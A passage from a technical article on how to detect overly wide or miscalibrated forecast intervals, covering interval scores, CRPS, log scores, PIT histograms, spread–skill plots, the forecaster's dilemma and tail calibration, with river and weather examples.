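Coverage well above the nominal level is the simplest sign that intervals are too wide. In the hidden-extremes example, coverage is 96.6%, almost seven standard errors above the 90% target in a test with 1,000 cases. In the visible-extremes example, coverage is 90.5%, which is close to the target and gives no sign of excess width. The mean width in that example is 13.1, but we can't tell whether that is too wide without another forecast to compare it with.

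Comparing interval widths is fair only between forecasts with similar coverage. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* reports coverage, width, and how much the widths vary. It treats any variation as a sign that the intervals adapt to the weather, but widths that varied at random would also pass this check.

Some indices combine coverage and width into a single number. A simple one multiplies the width by a weight c, which the user sets, and subtracts 1 if the interval contains the outcome. Lower values are better. If c is 0.061 in the visible-extremes example, the correct intervals average −0.61, but a forecaster can get a better score of −0.68 by giving ordinary cases intervals of ±1.94 and extreme cases intervals of zero width.

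Changing c does not solve this, because the correct interval scores best on ordinary cases only if c is 0.103, and on extreme cases only if c is 0.0103. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an earlier example from statistics, in which an interval scored better on a similar index by shrinking to a single point when uncertainty was highest.

### The interval score

Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score instead. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the score of one interval is

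(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better here, as in most recent work, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery used the opposite sign.

The nominal level determines the multiplier, which is 20 for a 90% interval. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, but also subtracts 20 if the outcome lies well above it. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the outcome has more than a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding the upper end. The best upper end is therefore the 95th percentile, and by the same reasoning the best lower end is the 5th. This holds for each case separately, so a forecaster can't reduce the expected penalty by neglecting storm days and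 covering more calm ones.

The two river forecasts discussed earlier were 180 to 260 and 0 to 615 cubic metres per second. If the peak is 230, the narrow interval scores 80 and the wide one scores 615. If the peak is 320, the narrow interval misses by 60 and scores 80 + 20 × 60, or 1,280, while the wide one still scores 615. The narrow forecast has the better score unless the peak is more than about 27 outside its interval.

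The score reveals the Gaussian interval's excess width in the hidden-extremes example, where its average is worse than the correct interval's (12.6 versus 10.4). The Gaussian interval has a smaller penalty for misses (4.6 versus 6.7), but its greater width (8.0 versus 3.8) outweighs this.

In the visible-extremes example, the correct intervals have an average score of 6.0 and the network's have 13.9, where lower is better. The intervals with no width for extreme cases did well on the index with the hand-set penalty, but their average score here is 12.0, twice that of the correct intervals. A constant interval of ±1.88 averages 10.4, better than the network's intervals even though it ignores the inputs.

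Smaller excesses in width are harder to detect. If the intervals for extreme cases were only twice as wide as necessary, the average score would be 7.2. That is much better than the constant interval's 10.4, but the score alone doesn't show that 6.0 was possible. With real data the best possible score is unknown, so the interval score reveals excess width only when a better forecast is available for comparison.

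Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on a simulated series in which the size of the next random change depends on the current value. They compared three kinds of 95% interval, all with coverage within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The correct intervals had a mean width of 4.00. A constant interval was 5.45 wide and scored 68% worse than the correct intervals. The third kind had the smallest mean width, 3.79, but shrank to a single point when the variance was highest, and scored 11% worse than the correct intervals.

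### CRPS and the log score

The interval score uses only the two ends of an interval, whereas the CRPS and the log score evaluate the whole forecast distribution. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has a closed form:

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome. For any forecast distribution, it equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws.

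When the outcome equals the predicted mean, the CRPS is 0.23σ, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the score. The two river forecasts both have a mean of 220, with standard deviations of 24 and 240. For a peak of 230, they score 7 and 56 cubic metres per second respectively, and for a peak of 320, they score 86 and 72.

The log score of a forecast density f is −log f(y), where y is the observed value. Its penalty for excess width is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the width. With natural logarithms, a normal forecast with ten times the right standard deviation scores only 1.8 worse on average than the correct one, and one with a hundred times the right standard deviation scores 4.1 worse. *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications* (Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with base-2 logarithms,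 which meteorologists call the ignorance score.

The CRPS and the log score both reveal the excess width in the hidden-extremes example if the comparison includes the true distribution. The network's Gaussian forecast has an average CRPS of 1.03, compared with 0.90 for the true distribution, and an average log score of 2.31, compared with 1.67. If all the candidates are Gaussian, however, the log score cannot reveal the excess, because the network's standard deviation of 2.44 gives the lowest average log score of any Gaussian forecast.

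### The PIT histogram

The PIT value is F(y), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome. If a river forecast gives a 70% chance of a peak below 240 and the peak is 240, the PIT value is 0.7. Calibrated forecasts produce PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. If the forecasts are too wide, too many outcomes land near the middle of their distributions and the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the forecasts are too narrow, the histogram rises at both ends.

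The hidden-extremes example produces a large hump. In a ten-bin histogram, the two middle bins hold 44% of the outcomes and the two outermost bins hold 3.9%, when each pair should hold 20%. More than half of that 3.9% lies outside the 99.9% interval, which should miss only one outcome in a thousand. Ten bins are too coarse to show this, so the histogram shows that the 90% interval is too wide but not that the 99.9% interval is too narrow.

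In the visible-extremes example, the hump is much smaller, with 23.4% of outcomes in the middle two bins instead of 20%. A test with 1,000 cases would probably detect it, because the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If the intervals for extreme cases were only twice as wide as necessary, the middle two bins would hold 20.9%, which is too close to 20% for the same test to detect.

A histogram can also be nearly flat when some forecasts are too wide. Haynes and colleagues describe a known example in which some forecasts are too high, some are too low, and some have the right mean but are too wide. The wide forecasts alone would produce a hump in the middle of the histogram, but the forecasts with the wrong mean add outcomes near the ends and flatten it. Errors in the mean of a river forecast on some days could likewise hide excess width on others.

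### Normalised residuals

The variance of the normalised residuals, (y − μ)/σ, falls below 1 when the predicted standard deviations are too large. Guth and colleagues used this test on their ship and wave forecasts. They also expect the residuals to have a mean of 0, but the residuals need not follow a normal distribution.

In the hidden-extremes example, the standardized residuals have a variance of exactly 1 because the Gaussian NLL has fitted the standard deviation to the errors. The forecast therefore passes the variance check, although its 90% interval is more than twice as wide as necessary. Only the shape of the residuals' distribution reveals the excess width. About 95% of the residuals lie between −1 and 1, compared with 68% for a normal distribution, and 1.6% lie beyond ±4, where a normal distribution would have almost none.

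Guth and colleagues interpret tails heavier than normal as a sign of overfitting, meaning that some errors are larger than the forecast allowed for. In this example, the errors for the most extreme outcomes are that large, but the network has not overfitted. Widening all the intervals in response would make the 90% interval even worse. Heavy tails also make the test less precise. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the variance is 0.2 in this example, compared with 0.045 for normally distributed residuals.

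The variance also doesn't show that the ±100 intervals in the visible-extremes example are too wide. The ordinary cases contribute 0.95 and the extreme cases almost nothing, so the variance is about one standard error below 1 in a test of 1,000 cases. It would not fall below 0.95 even if the intervals for extreme cases were infinitely wide.

Guth and colleagues recommend plotting the predicted uncertainties as well. In the visible-extremes example, this would show a separate group of cases with a predicted standard deviation of about 61. The forecaster can use the plot to choose which cases to investigate, but not to judge whether their errors justify the width.

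### Comparing predicted spread with actual error

A spread–skill plot groups cases into bins by their predicted standard deviation, then compares the predicted standard deviation in each bin with the typical size of the errors. In a calibrated forecast, the two match in every bin. If the errors in a bin are typically smaller than the predicted standard deviation, the intervals in that bin are too wide.

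Levi and colleagues put the same number of cases in each bin. For the spread, they average the predicted variances in the bin and take the square root, which gives the root mean variance (RMV). They compare it with the root mean squared error (RMSE) and summarise the differences as the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE):

ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

With 20 bins, all the extreme cases in the visible-extremes example fall in the last bin. The predicted spread there is 61 and the typical error is 10, so the plot shows that these intervals are about six times too wide. In the other 19 bins, spread and error are both about 1.

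The ENCE makes this hard to see because it averages over all the bins. The last bin has a relative gap of 0.84, which adds only 0.04 to the average. With 1,000 cases, random variation alone would give a perfect forecast an ENCE of about 0.08, and the network's would be about 0.12.

The ENCE also understates excess width because it divides by the predicted spread, so the relative gap in a bin with overly wide intervals cannot exceed 1. A bin has a gap of 0.9 if its predicted standard deviation is ten times too large, but a gap of 9 if it is ten times too small.

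In the hidden-extremes example, every case has the same predicted standard deviation, which equals the typical error, so the plot is a single point in the right place and the ENCE is zero. Levi and colleagues detect constant predictions with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations divided by their mean, and they consider high values desirable. However, worse forecasts can also raise this coefficient. In the visible-extremes example, inflating the predicted standard deviations of the extreme cases raises it from 1.4 to 3.3.

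### An overall ratio can point the wrong way

Haynes and colleagues summarise the plot with a spread–skill ratio, which is the mean predicted standard deviation divided by the RMSE over all cases. They interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the forecasts are too wide on average, and below 1 as too narrow.

This interpretation can fail when the spread varies a lot between cases. In the visible-extremes example, the correct standard deviations average 1.45 but the RMSE is 2.44, because squaring gives the extreme cases more weight. Perfect forecasts therefore have a ratio of 0.59 and look much too narrow. The ratio reaches 1 only when the standard deviations for extreme cases are three times too large. Replacing the mean standard deviation with the root mean variance avoids this problem, because the root mean variance equals the RMSE when the forecasts are correct.

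Haynes and colleagues tested their tools on neural networks that estimate dewpoint, a measure of humidity, at 256 heights in the atmosphere. The inputs came from a weather model and a satellite, and weather balloons provided the true values. One network predicted a normal distribution, another predicted a more flexible distribution that could be lopsided, and a third predicted an ensemble of 60 values.

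All three networks were well calibrated for the vast majority of cases, where the predicted spread was below about 8°C, but their forecasts were too wide for the few cases with a larger spread. Yet the overall ratios of 0.91, 0.98 and 0.88 would suggest that all three were slightly overconfident, perhaps partly because the ratio compares a plain average with a root mean square. The PIT histograms of the normal and flexible networks had only a slight hump in the middle, so here too the plot split by predicted spread gave the clearest evidence of excess width.

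The discard test removes the most uncertain cases step by step and checks whether the average error falls. It is useful for deciding when to ignore a forecast. But it depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked, so a forecast whose intervals are all ten times too wide would do just as well as one with correct intervals.

Splitting cases by predicted spread cannot reveal errors that arise when a network gives different cases the same spread. If a network gave the constant interval of ±1.88 in the visible-extremes example, all the cases would fall into one bin. Splitting by the inputs would show that the interval is slightly too wide for ordinary cases and far too narrow for extreme ones. It would also expose the ±100 intervals, so a forecaster who suspects a problem on storm days should use both splits.

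### Separating miscalibration from discrimination

A poor average score can have two causes: the forecasts may state the wrong probabilities, or they may fail to distinguish cases with different outcomes. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the score into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The mean score of a set of forecasts can be split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The first step is to recalibrate the forecasts by replacing each one with the distribution of outcomes among cases that received the same or a similar forecast. Miscalibration is how much this improves the mean score, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains for yes-or-no events. Uncertainty is the mean score from always forecasting the long-run distribution, and discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score.

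The table applies this to the mean CRPS in the two worked examples. Uncertainty is 0.904 in every row because the outcomes have the same long-run distribution in both examples.

| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution for every case | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden extremes, Gaussian network | 1.033 | 0.129 | 0 |
| Visible extremes, correct forecasts | 0.818 | 0 | 0.086 |
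| Visible extremes, extreme cases twice too wide | 0.864 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| Visible extremes, extreme cases ±100 | 1.279 | 0.461 | 0.086 |

The ±100 forecasts have a worse total score than the long-run distribution, but the split shows that they distinguish extreme cases from ordinary ones. Correcting their widths would therefore produce the best forecast in the table. The Gaussian forecast in the hidden-extremes example has no discrimination, so correcting it can at best match the long-run distribution. When the intervals for extreme cases are twice as wide as they should be, the total score is good and only the miscalibration term shows room for improvement. Intervals that are too narrow and means that are wrong also raise this term, so a high value does not by itself show that intervals are too wide.

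With real data, two cases rarely receive exactly the same forecast, so the recalibrated forecasts have to be estimated. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) estimates them with an isotonic method, which assumes that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. This method guarantees that none of the three parts is negative, which earlier methods did not always do.

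### Why proper scores can disagree

The true distribution is best under every proper score, but different proper scores can rank wrong forecasts differently. In the visible-extremes example, the ±100 forecasts do worse than the long-run distribution under both the CRPS (1.28 versus 0.90) and the interval score (13.9 versus 10.4), but better under the log score (1.60 versus 1.67). The log score rewards them for getting the ordinary cases right and only slightly penalizes the enormous width of the rest.

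The disagreement is even larger in the hidden-extremes example. The normal forecast with the lowest CRPS has a standard deviation of 1.10. Its log score is 3.47, compared with 2.31 for the network, because it assigns a tiny density to the extreme outcomes. Yet its 90% interval is ±1.81, close to the ±1.88 needed to cover 90% of outcomes.

Gneiting and Raftery found the same kind of disagreement between scores in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model that differed too little from one another, so Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the runs' standard deviation by a constant factor and looked for the value that gave the best score. The best factor was 2.41 for the log score and 1.62 for the CRPS, which made the log score's intervals almost 50% wider. The 90% intervals reached their target coverage at a factor of 2.11. Gneiting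 and Raftery attributed the log score's larger factor to cases in which the five runs almost coincided but were wrong.

They also tried two other proper scores based on the density. The quadratic score gave a factor of 2.18 and the spherical score gave 1.84. This order fits a later result by Buchweitz and colleagues that, when a forecast's scale is wrong by a given factor, the quadratic score penalises excess width less than insufficient width, the spherical score penalises both equally, and the CRPS penalises excess width more.

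The choice of score also changed the ranking of the neural networks that Haynes and colleagues trained on artificial data. The CRPS ranked the ensemble network first, the flexible distribution second and the normal distribution third, while the ignorance score reversed that order. The ensemble network had been trained on the CRPS, which probably improved its CRPS result.

In a separate task, predicting thunderstorms over Taiwan, a dropout network had a better CRPS than a quantile network, by 0.020 to 0.034, while the quantile network did better on the spread–skill plot and the discard test. Haynes and colleagues conclude that a single score is not enough. But in one of their case studies, the quantile network's 97.5th percentile for the probability of a storm was close to 100% everywhere on the map, including areas without storms. The CRPS penalises intervals that wide, so the quantile network's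 worse score may reflect a real weakness.

For someone who uses only a 90% interval, the interval score at that level is the most direct measure. It does not depend on how the forecast distributes probability inside the interval or far beyond it. The CRPS is better when several levels matter, and some versions give extra weight to high outcomes.

| Tool | Sign of excess width | What it can miss |
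|---|---|---|
| Coverage and mean width | Coverage above the nominal level, or greater width than a rival with equal coverage | Excess width in a rare group |
| Interval score | A narrower forecast scores better | Excess width when no better forecast is available |
| CRPS | A narrower forecast scores better | Which cases are too wide |
| Log score | A forecast with a better shape or spread scores better | Enormous widths in a few cases, which cost little |
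| PIT histogram | A hump in the middle | Excess width in a rare group, or errors that cancel out |
| Normalised residuals | Variance below 1 | A wrong shape, or excess width in a rare group |
| Spread–skill plot | Errors smaller than the predicted spread in a bin | A wrong shape, or different cases with the same predicted spread |
| ENCE | None, as it rises for intervals that are too wide or too narrow | A single bad bin among many good ones |
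| Score decomposition | High miscalibration | Whether the intervals are too wide or too narrow |

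## Why is it misleading to score forecasts only on the events that turned out extreme?

If a city scores its river forecasts only on days when the river flooded, it leaves out every false alarm. This favours forecasts that predict floods too often or with far too much spread. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy when forecasts are scored only on disasters.

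### Selecting by outcome changes the best forecast

A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to the true distribution of the outcomes in the test set. If the test set contains only extreme outcomes, the best forecast is the distribution of extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues state the general rule. Let g be the true density, and multiply the score of each case by a weight w(y) that depends on its outcome y. The forecast with the best average score is then

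f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz

Scoring only the outcomes above a threshold is the same as giving those outcomes a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The best-scoring forecast then gives no probability to anything below the threshold, even if almost all outcomes fall there. The forecaster doesn't know in advance which days will count, so getting the best score means issuing this forecast every day.

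A network that outputs a normal distribution cannot cut off the middle of its forecast, but it can raise the standard deviation. Suppose that outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and that the log score counts only those beyond ±2. For a normal forecast with a mean of zero, the best variance is the average squared outcome among the cases that count. Integrating y²φ(y) by parts gives this average:

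S = 1 + 2φ(2) / (1 − Φ(2)) = 1 + 2 × 0.0540 / 0.02275 = 5.75

The standard deviation that scores best on the selected cases is the square root of S, or 2.40, although the true one is 1. A forecast with this inflated standard deviation has an average log score of 2.29 on those cases, compared with 3.79 for the correct forecast (lower is better). Over all cases, the correct forecast scores better, with 1.42 compared with 1.88. The inflated forecast's 90% interval is ±3.94 and covers 99.99% of all outcomes. Coverage on the selected cases is just as misleading, because the correct interval of ±1.645 contains none of them.

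The effect is much larger in the hidden-extremes example. If the score counts only outcomes beyond ±4, a standard deviation of 11.9 scores best. The resulting 90% interval is ±19.6 for every case, about ten times as wide as the ±1.88 that would be enough.

### A badly biased forecast wins

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. As in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each outcome scattered around a random mean μ. Here, the variance was 1/3 for μ and 2/3 for the scatter. The "perfect" and "unconditional" forecasters correspond to the ideal and climatological forecasters in Gneiting's simulation. A third forecaster, the "extremist", knew μ but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows average scores over all outcomes and over the highest 5%, which were those above 1.64.

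| Forecaster | CRPS, all | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, all | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist has by far the worst scores overall but the best scores on the highest outcomes. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When μ determined the outcome almost exactly, the perfect forecaster also had the best scores on the highest outcomes. Similarly, if upstream rainfall almost completely determined the next day's peak flow, scoring only the flood days would do little harm.

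The economy is much harder to predict. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. One simple model predicted growth from its own past values and assumed a constant variance. A more flexible version let the variance and the other coefficients change over time. For growth in the current quarter, the flexible model had the better CRPS (0.292 versus 0.330). On the quarters with growth below 0.1%, the simple model did slightly better on the CRPS (0.654 versus 0.659) and clearly better on the log score (1.63 versus 2.02).

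Constant-variance models generally gave wider intervals in this study, which probably helped them on the selected quarters. Those quarters were only about 10% of the data, roughly 11 quarters, so the small CRPS difference means little by itself. Strangely, on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter. Over all quarters, they did better in the current quarter, as one would expect.

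Scoring only extreme events also made a Gaussian weather forecast look better than it was. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Gaussian regression to the European weather centre's ensemble of temperature forecasts and compared it with two AI models on record-breaking heat. The regression matched its variance to the squared errors, as the Gaussian NLL does. Between 9% and 16% of observed records exceeded every value in a sample from the Gaussian forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2 and 39% to 45% for the original ensemble.

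The Gaussian forecast therefore looked as good as the AI model on the records that occurred, but it also predicted too many records that never occurred. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), includes these false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the original ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, while the Gaussian forecast improved on it by 14%.

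### Choosing cases by their inputs or forecasts

A city can still examine storm days separately, as long as it chooses them without looking at the outcomes. If a forecast is the true distribution given the inputs, it is still correct on any set of days chosen by those inputs. Lerch and colleagues similarly note that if the outcomes following each forecast match its stated distribution, they still match when only cases with certain forecasts are examined.

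In the visible-extremes example, the extreme cases have a standard deviation of 10, and the inputs identify them. When these cases are selected by their inputs, correct 90% intervals still cover 90% of the outcomes, and a standard deviation of 10 still gets the best log score. Selecting outcomes beyond ±5 instead picks out 62% of the extreme cases and almost none of the ordinary ones. The same intervals then cover only 84% of the selected outcomes, and the standard deviation with the best log score rises to 12.5. Selecting by outcome therefore makes correct forecasts look too narrow, even though nearly all the selected cases are extreme either way.

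If two networks use the same inputs, a fair comparison could include every day on which either predicts a large standard deviation. But choosing days by their inputs cannot isolate extremes that the inputs do not signal, such as a cloudburst after the forecast is issued. To assess forecasts of those extremes, the city has to keep all the days and change how it scores the forecasts.

### Scores that emphasise high values

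The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every case but gives more weight to part of the range of possible outcomes:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary CRPS. To emphasise floods, w can be 1 above a flood threshold and 0 below it.

The score stays proper because the weight depends on z, a point on the scale of possible flows, not on the outcome y. At each z, the average squared difference is smallest when F(z) is the true probability, and a weight chosen in advance doesn't change that. On a day without a flood, any probability the forecast assigned to flows above the threshold still adds to the penalty. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses the score to avoid the forecaster's dilemma when comparing an AI rainfall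 model with a physics-based one.

The two river forecasts from earlier sections both have a mean of 220 cubic metres per second, with standard deviations of 24 and 240. Suppose the flood threshold is 400. If the peak is 230, the narrow forecast has a threshold-weighted CRPS of almost zero and the wide one scores 4. If the peak is 500, the narrow forecast scores 100 and the wide one scores 70. If these were the only possible peaks, the wide forecast would have the lower average score only when floods happened on more than about one day in nine. Scoring only the flood days would make the wide forecast look better however rare floods were.

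The censored likelihood score adapts the log score in a similar way. With the same choice of weight and a threshold r, it is

- −log f(y) if the outcome is above the threshold
- −log F(r) if it is not

When the outcome is below the threshold, the score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to staying below it. In the river example, the wide forecast would now score better if the flood happened on more than about one day in 250. Like the ordinary log score, this version penalizes excess width less than its CRPS counterpart does.

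The perfect forecaster again ranked first under both scores in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With a threshold of 1.64, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. This score barely separated the perfect and unconditional forecasters, although the ordinary CRPS separated them clearly.

The threshold-weighted CRPS also gives the same score to forecasts that differ only below the threshold. The lower end of a river forecast could be far too low without affecting the score. Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises gradually around the threshold, so that lower values have some influence.

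*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared weather models on two-day forecasts of heat far beyond local records, and its results show how much the treatment of false alarms can matter. The European centre's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases where it did occur, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 17.9% worse than the ensemble's, but over all cases its threshold-weighted CRPS was 60.9% better.

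That improvement came from fewer false alarms, because WeatherNext 2 was penalized more than the ensemble on the heat that occurred. It predicted such heat only about two-thirds as often as the heat occurred. The ensemble's false alarms may also be partly an artefact, since Van Velthoven and colleagues defined the records with a dataset whose climate differs somewhat from the ensemble's. A good weighted score therefore does not guarantee good forecasts of the extremes that occur.

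### Tail calibration

Scores compare forecasts with one another, but a city may also want to know whether its flood probabilities are right. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define tail calibration by two conditions on outcomes above a high threshold t:

- **Occurrence:** outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts predict. The occurrence ratio, which is the number of exceedances divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, should be 1.
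- **Severity:** when an outcome y exceeds t, it does so by amounts that match the forecast. The excess PIT value, (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), should be uniform between 0 and 1 across these cases.

Strictly, both conditions must hold in the limit as the threshold approaches the highest possible outcome. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) instead uses a fixed threshold, which is easier to check and suits a city with a known flood level.

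The severity condition selects cases by outcome, but it compares them only with the part of the forecast above the threshold, so correct forecasts pass. A forecast that predicts ten times too many floods could also pass if the predicted sizes were right, so the occurrence condition, which uses all cases, is essential.

A Gaussian forecast can fail the two conditions in different ways. The first row of the table shows a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 for outcomes whose true standard deviation is 1. The other rows show the Gaussian forecast from the hidden-extremes example, which has a standard deviation of 2.44. If a forecast were calibrated, half of the outcomes above the threshold would fall below the median it predicts for such outcomes.

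| Forecast | Threshold | Predicted exceedances | Actual exceedances | Occurrence ratio | Exceedances below predicted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice too wide | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 | 89% |
| Hidden extremes | 4 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 0.34 | 8% |
| Hidden extremes | 5.3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Hidden extremes | 10 | 0.002% | 0.8% | 380 | 6% |

The forecast that is twice as wide as it should be predicts too many exceedances and overstates their size. The hidden-extremes forecast also predicts too many outcomes above 4, but those that occur are much larger than it predicts. Above 5.3, it predicts the right number of exceedances, so only the severity condition reveals the problem. Above 10, it predicts far too few.

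The Gaussian weather forecasts tested by Wessel and colleagues predicted that temperatures would exceed high thresholds more often than they did, and the error grew with the threshold. The ratio of observed to predicted exceedances was 0.89 for the local 90th percentile and 0.72 for records.

Checks on the whole distribution can miss such errors. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) shows a PIT histogram that is flat overall, although the excess PIT values are far from uniform. Errors on different kinds of days can still cancel out in a tail check, so Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the check within groups of cases with similar inputs.

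They applied their method to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. Two statistical corrections of the same weather model gave forecasts that looked well calibrated overall. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier upper tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was too light for heavy rain.

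Allen and colleagues conclude that the other version was tail calibrated, which is a little generous. Their tests rejected the calibration of its severity at thresholds of 5 and 10 millimetres at the 5% level, and narrowly rejected the calibration of its occurrence at 15. But with so many forecasts, even small errors can lead to a rejection, and the logistic version did far worse.

### What average scores miss in the far tail

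Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, argue that even weighted scores distinguish poorly between forecasts of extremes. In their proof, they take the true distribution and replace its tail above a high value u with a completely different one. Because outcomes above u are rare, this hardly changes the average weighted CRPS, and a high enough u makes the change as small as one likes. Allen and colleagues cite a similar proof for all proper scores and show that using several scores together does not solve the problem.

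The objection is strongest for levels such as 99.9%, where the far tail determines the interval. If a 90% interval is several times too wide, the forecast puts too much probability on values that can be checked against the test set, so its average score gets worse. In a million-case simulation by Taillardat and colleagues, a forecast whose scale was 80% too large had a CRPS 22.9% worse than that of the ideal forecast. With a scale 10% too large, the CRPS was only 0.5% worse, a difference that could not be detected with a small test set.

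Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at the distribution of the CRPS values instead of their average. They take the cases with outcomes above a threshold u and measure how far the distribution of their CRPS values is from a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold. Call this distance Ω(F) for the forecast and Ω(G) for the long-run distribution of outcomes. The index is

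T = 1 − Ω(G) / Ω(F)

The scores of the long-run forecast should follow the Pareto distribution closely, so the distance Ω(G) should be small. A forecast that uses information about the extremes should have a larger distance and an index closer to 1. In the simulation, the index ranked the calibrated forecasts correctly, from the long-run forecast up to the ideal one. Taillardat and colleagues explain this ranking intuitively but leave the theory to later work.

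The index does not help to find intervals that are too wide. The forecasts with too large a scale scored higher on it than the ideal forecast. Taillardat and colleagues warn that the index is valid only for calibrated forecasts, so anyone using it would have to rule out excess width first.

### How many extreme cases are enough?

Choosing storm days by their inputs avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it often leaves few cases. Full coverage of 20 extreme cases was already weak evidence that the intervals are too wide, and full coverage of 10 storm days is even weaker. Correct 90% intervals would cover all ten peaks 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Intervals wide enough to cover 99.9% of peaks would do so 99% of the time, which is less than three times as often.

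With 50 storm days, correct 90% intervals would cover every peak only 0.5% of the time, so full coverage would be strong evidence that the intervals are too wide. The chance first drops below 5% at 29 storm days, which requires a test set of about 580 days if storms make up 5% of days. For 99% intervals, reaching that threshold would take 299 storm days, or about 16 years of daily records.

Smaller errors take more data to detect. If intervals cover 95% of storm peaks instead of 90%, it takes about 144 storm days for the difference to reach two standard errors. These figures assume independent cases, but storms often last several days, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that neighbouring cases in their data may belong to the same weather event. The effective number of cases can therefore be much smaller.

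Weighted scores use all the days, but they also become unreliable when few outcomes exceed the threshold. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a normal forecast with an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast, but as the threshold rose, tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured the normal forecast more and more often.

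If no outcome in the test set exceeds the threshold, any probability a forecast places above it only adds to the penalty, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better even if its tail is wrong. A city that sets the threshold above every flood in its records could choose a forecast that is too narrow for the next flood. Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary log score often detected differences between forecasts at least as well as the weighted scores did, even when the differences were in the tail.

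## Does training with a different distribution or loss give narrower intervals?

Training with a different distribution or loss usually gives narrower 90% intervals if a few extreme outcomes made the intervals wide. Under the Gaussian NLL, the push from one outcome towards a larger standard deviation grows with its squared error. Predicting a heavier-tailed distribution, or training on the CRPS or on quantiles, limits that push. The results are less reliable at the 99.9% level, where some of these alternatives give even narrower intervals than Gaussian ones that were already too narrow.

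### How the Student t distribution limits one extreme

Pourkamali-Anaraki's t-network gave much narrower 90% intervals than a Gaussian network on several datasets. It outputs a location μ, which is the centre of the forecast, a scale s, which sets its spread, and the degrees of freedom ν. Lower values of ν give heavier tails, and for large ν the distribution is almost normal. The interval runs from μ − ts to μ + ts, where the factor t depends on ν and the nominal level.

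The loss is again the negative log-likelihood. Without the terms that depend only on ν, it is

log s + ½(ν + 1) log(1 + (y − μ)² / (νs²))

The squared error now sits inside a logarithm, so the loss grows slowly as the error gets large. Let z be the error divided by the predicted scale, which for a normal forecast is the standard deviation. The slopes with respect to the scale are then

- for the Gaussian NLL, (1/σ) × (1 − z²)
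- for the t likelihood, (1/s) × (1 − (ν + 1)z² / (ν + z²))

A negative slope pushes the scale up. The Gaussian slope has no lower limit, but in the t slope, z²/(ν + z²) never exceeds 1, so the bracket never falls below −ν. With ν = 3, an outcome 10 scale units from the centre pushes the scale up 2.9 times as hard as an outcome at the centre pushes it down, compared with 99 times as hard under the Gaussian NLL.

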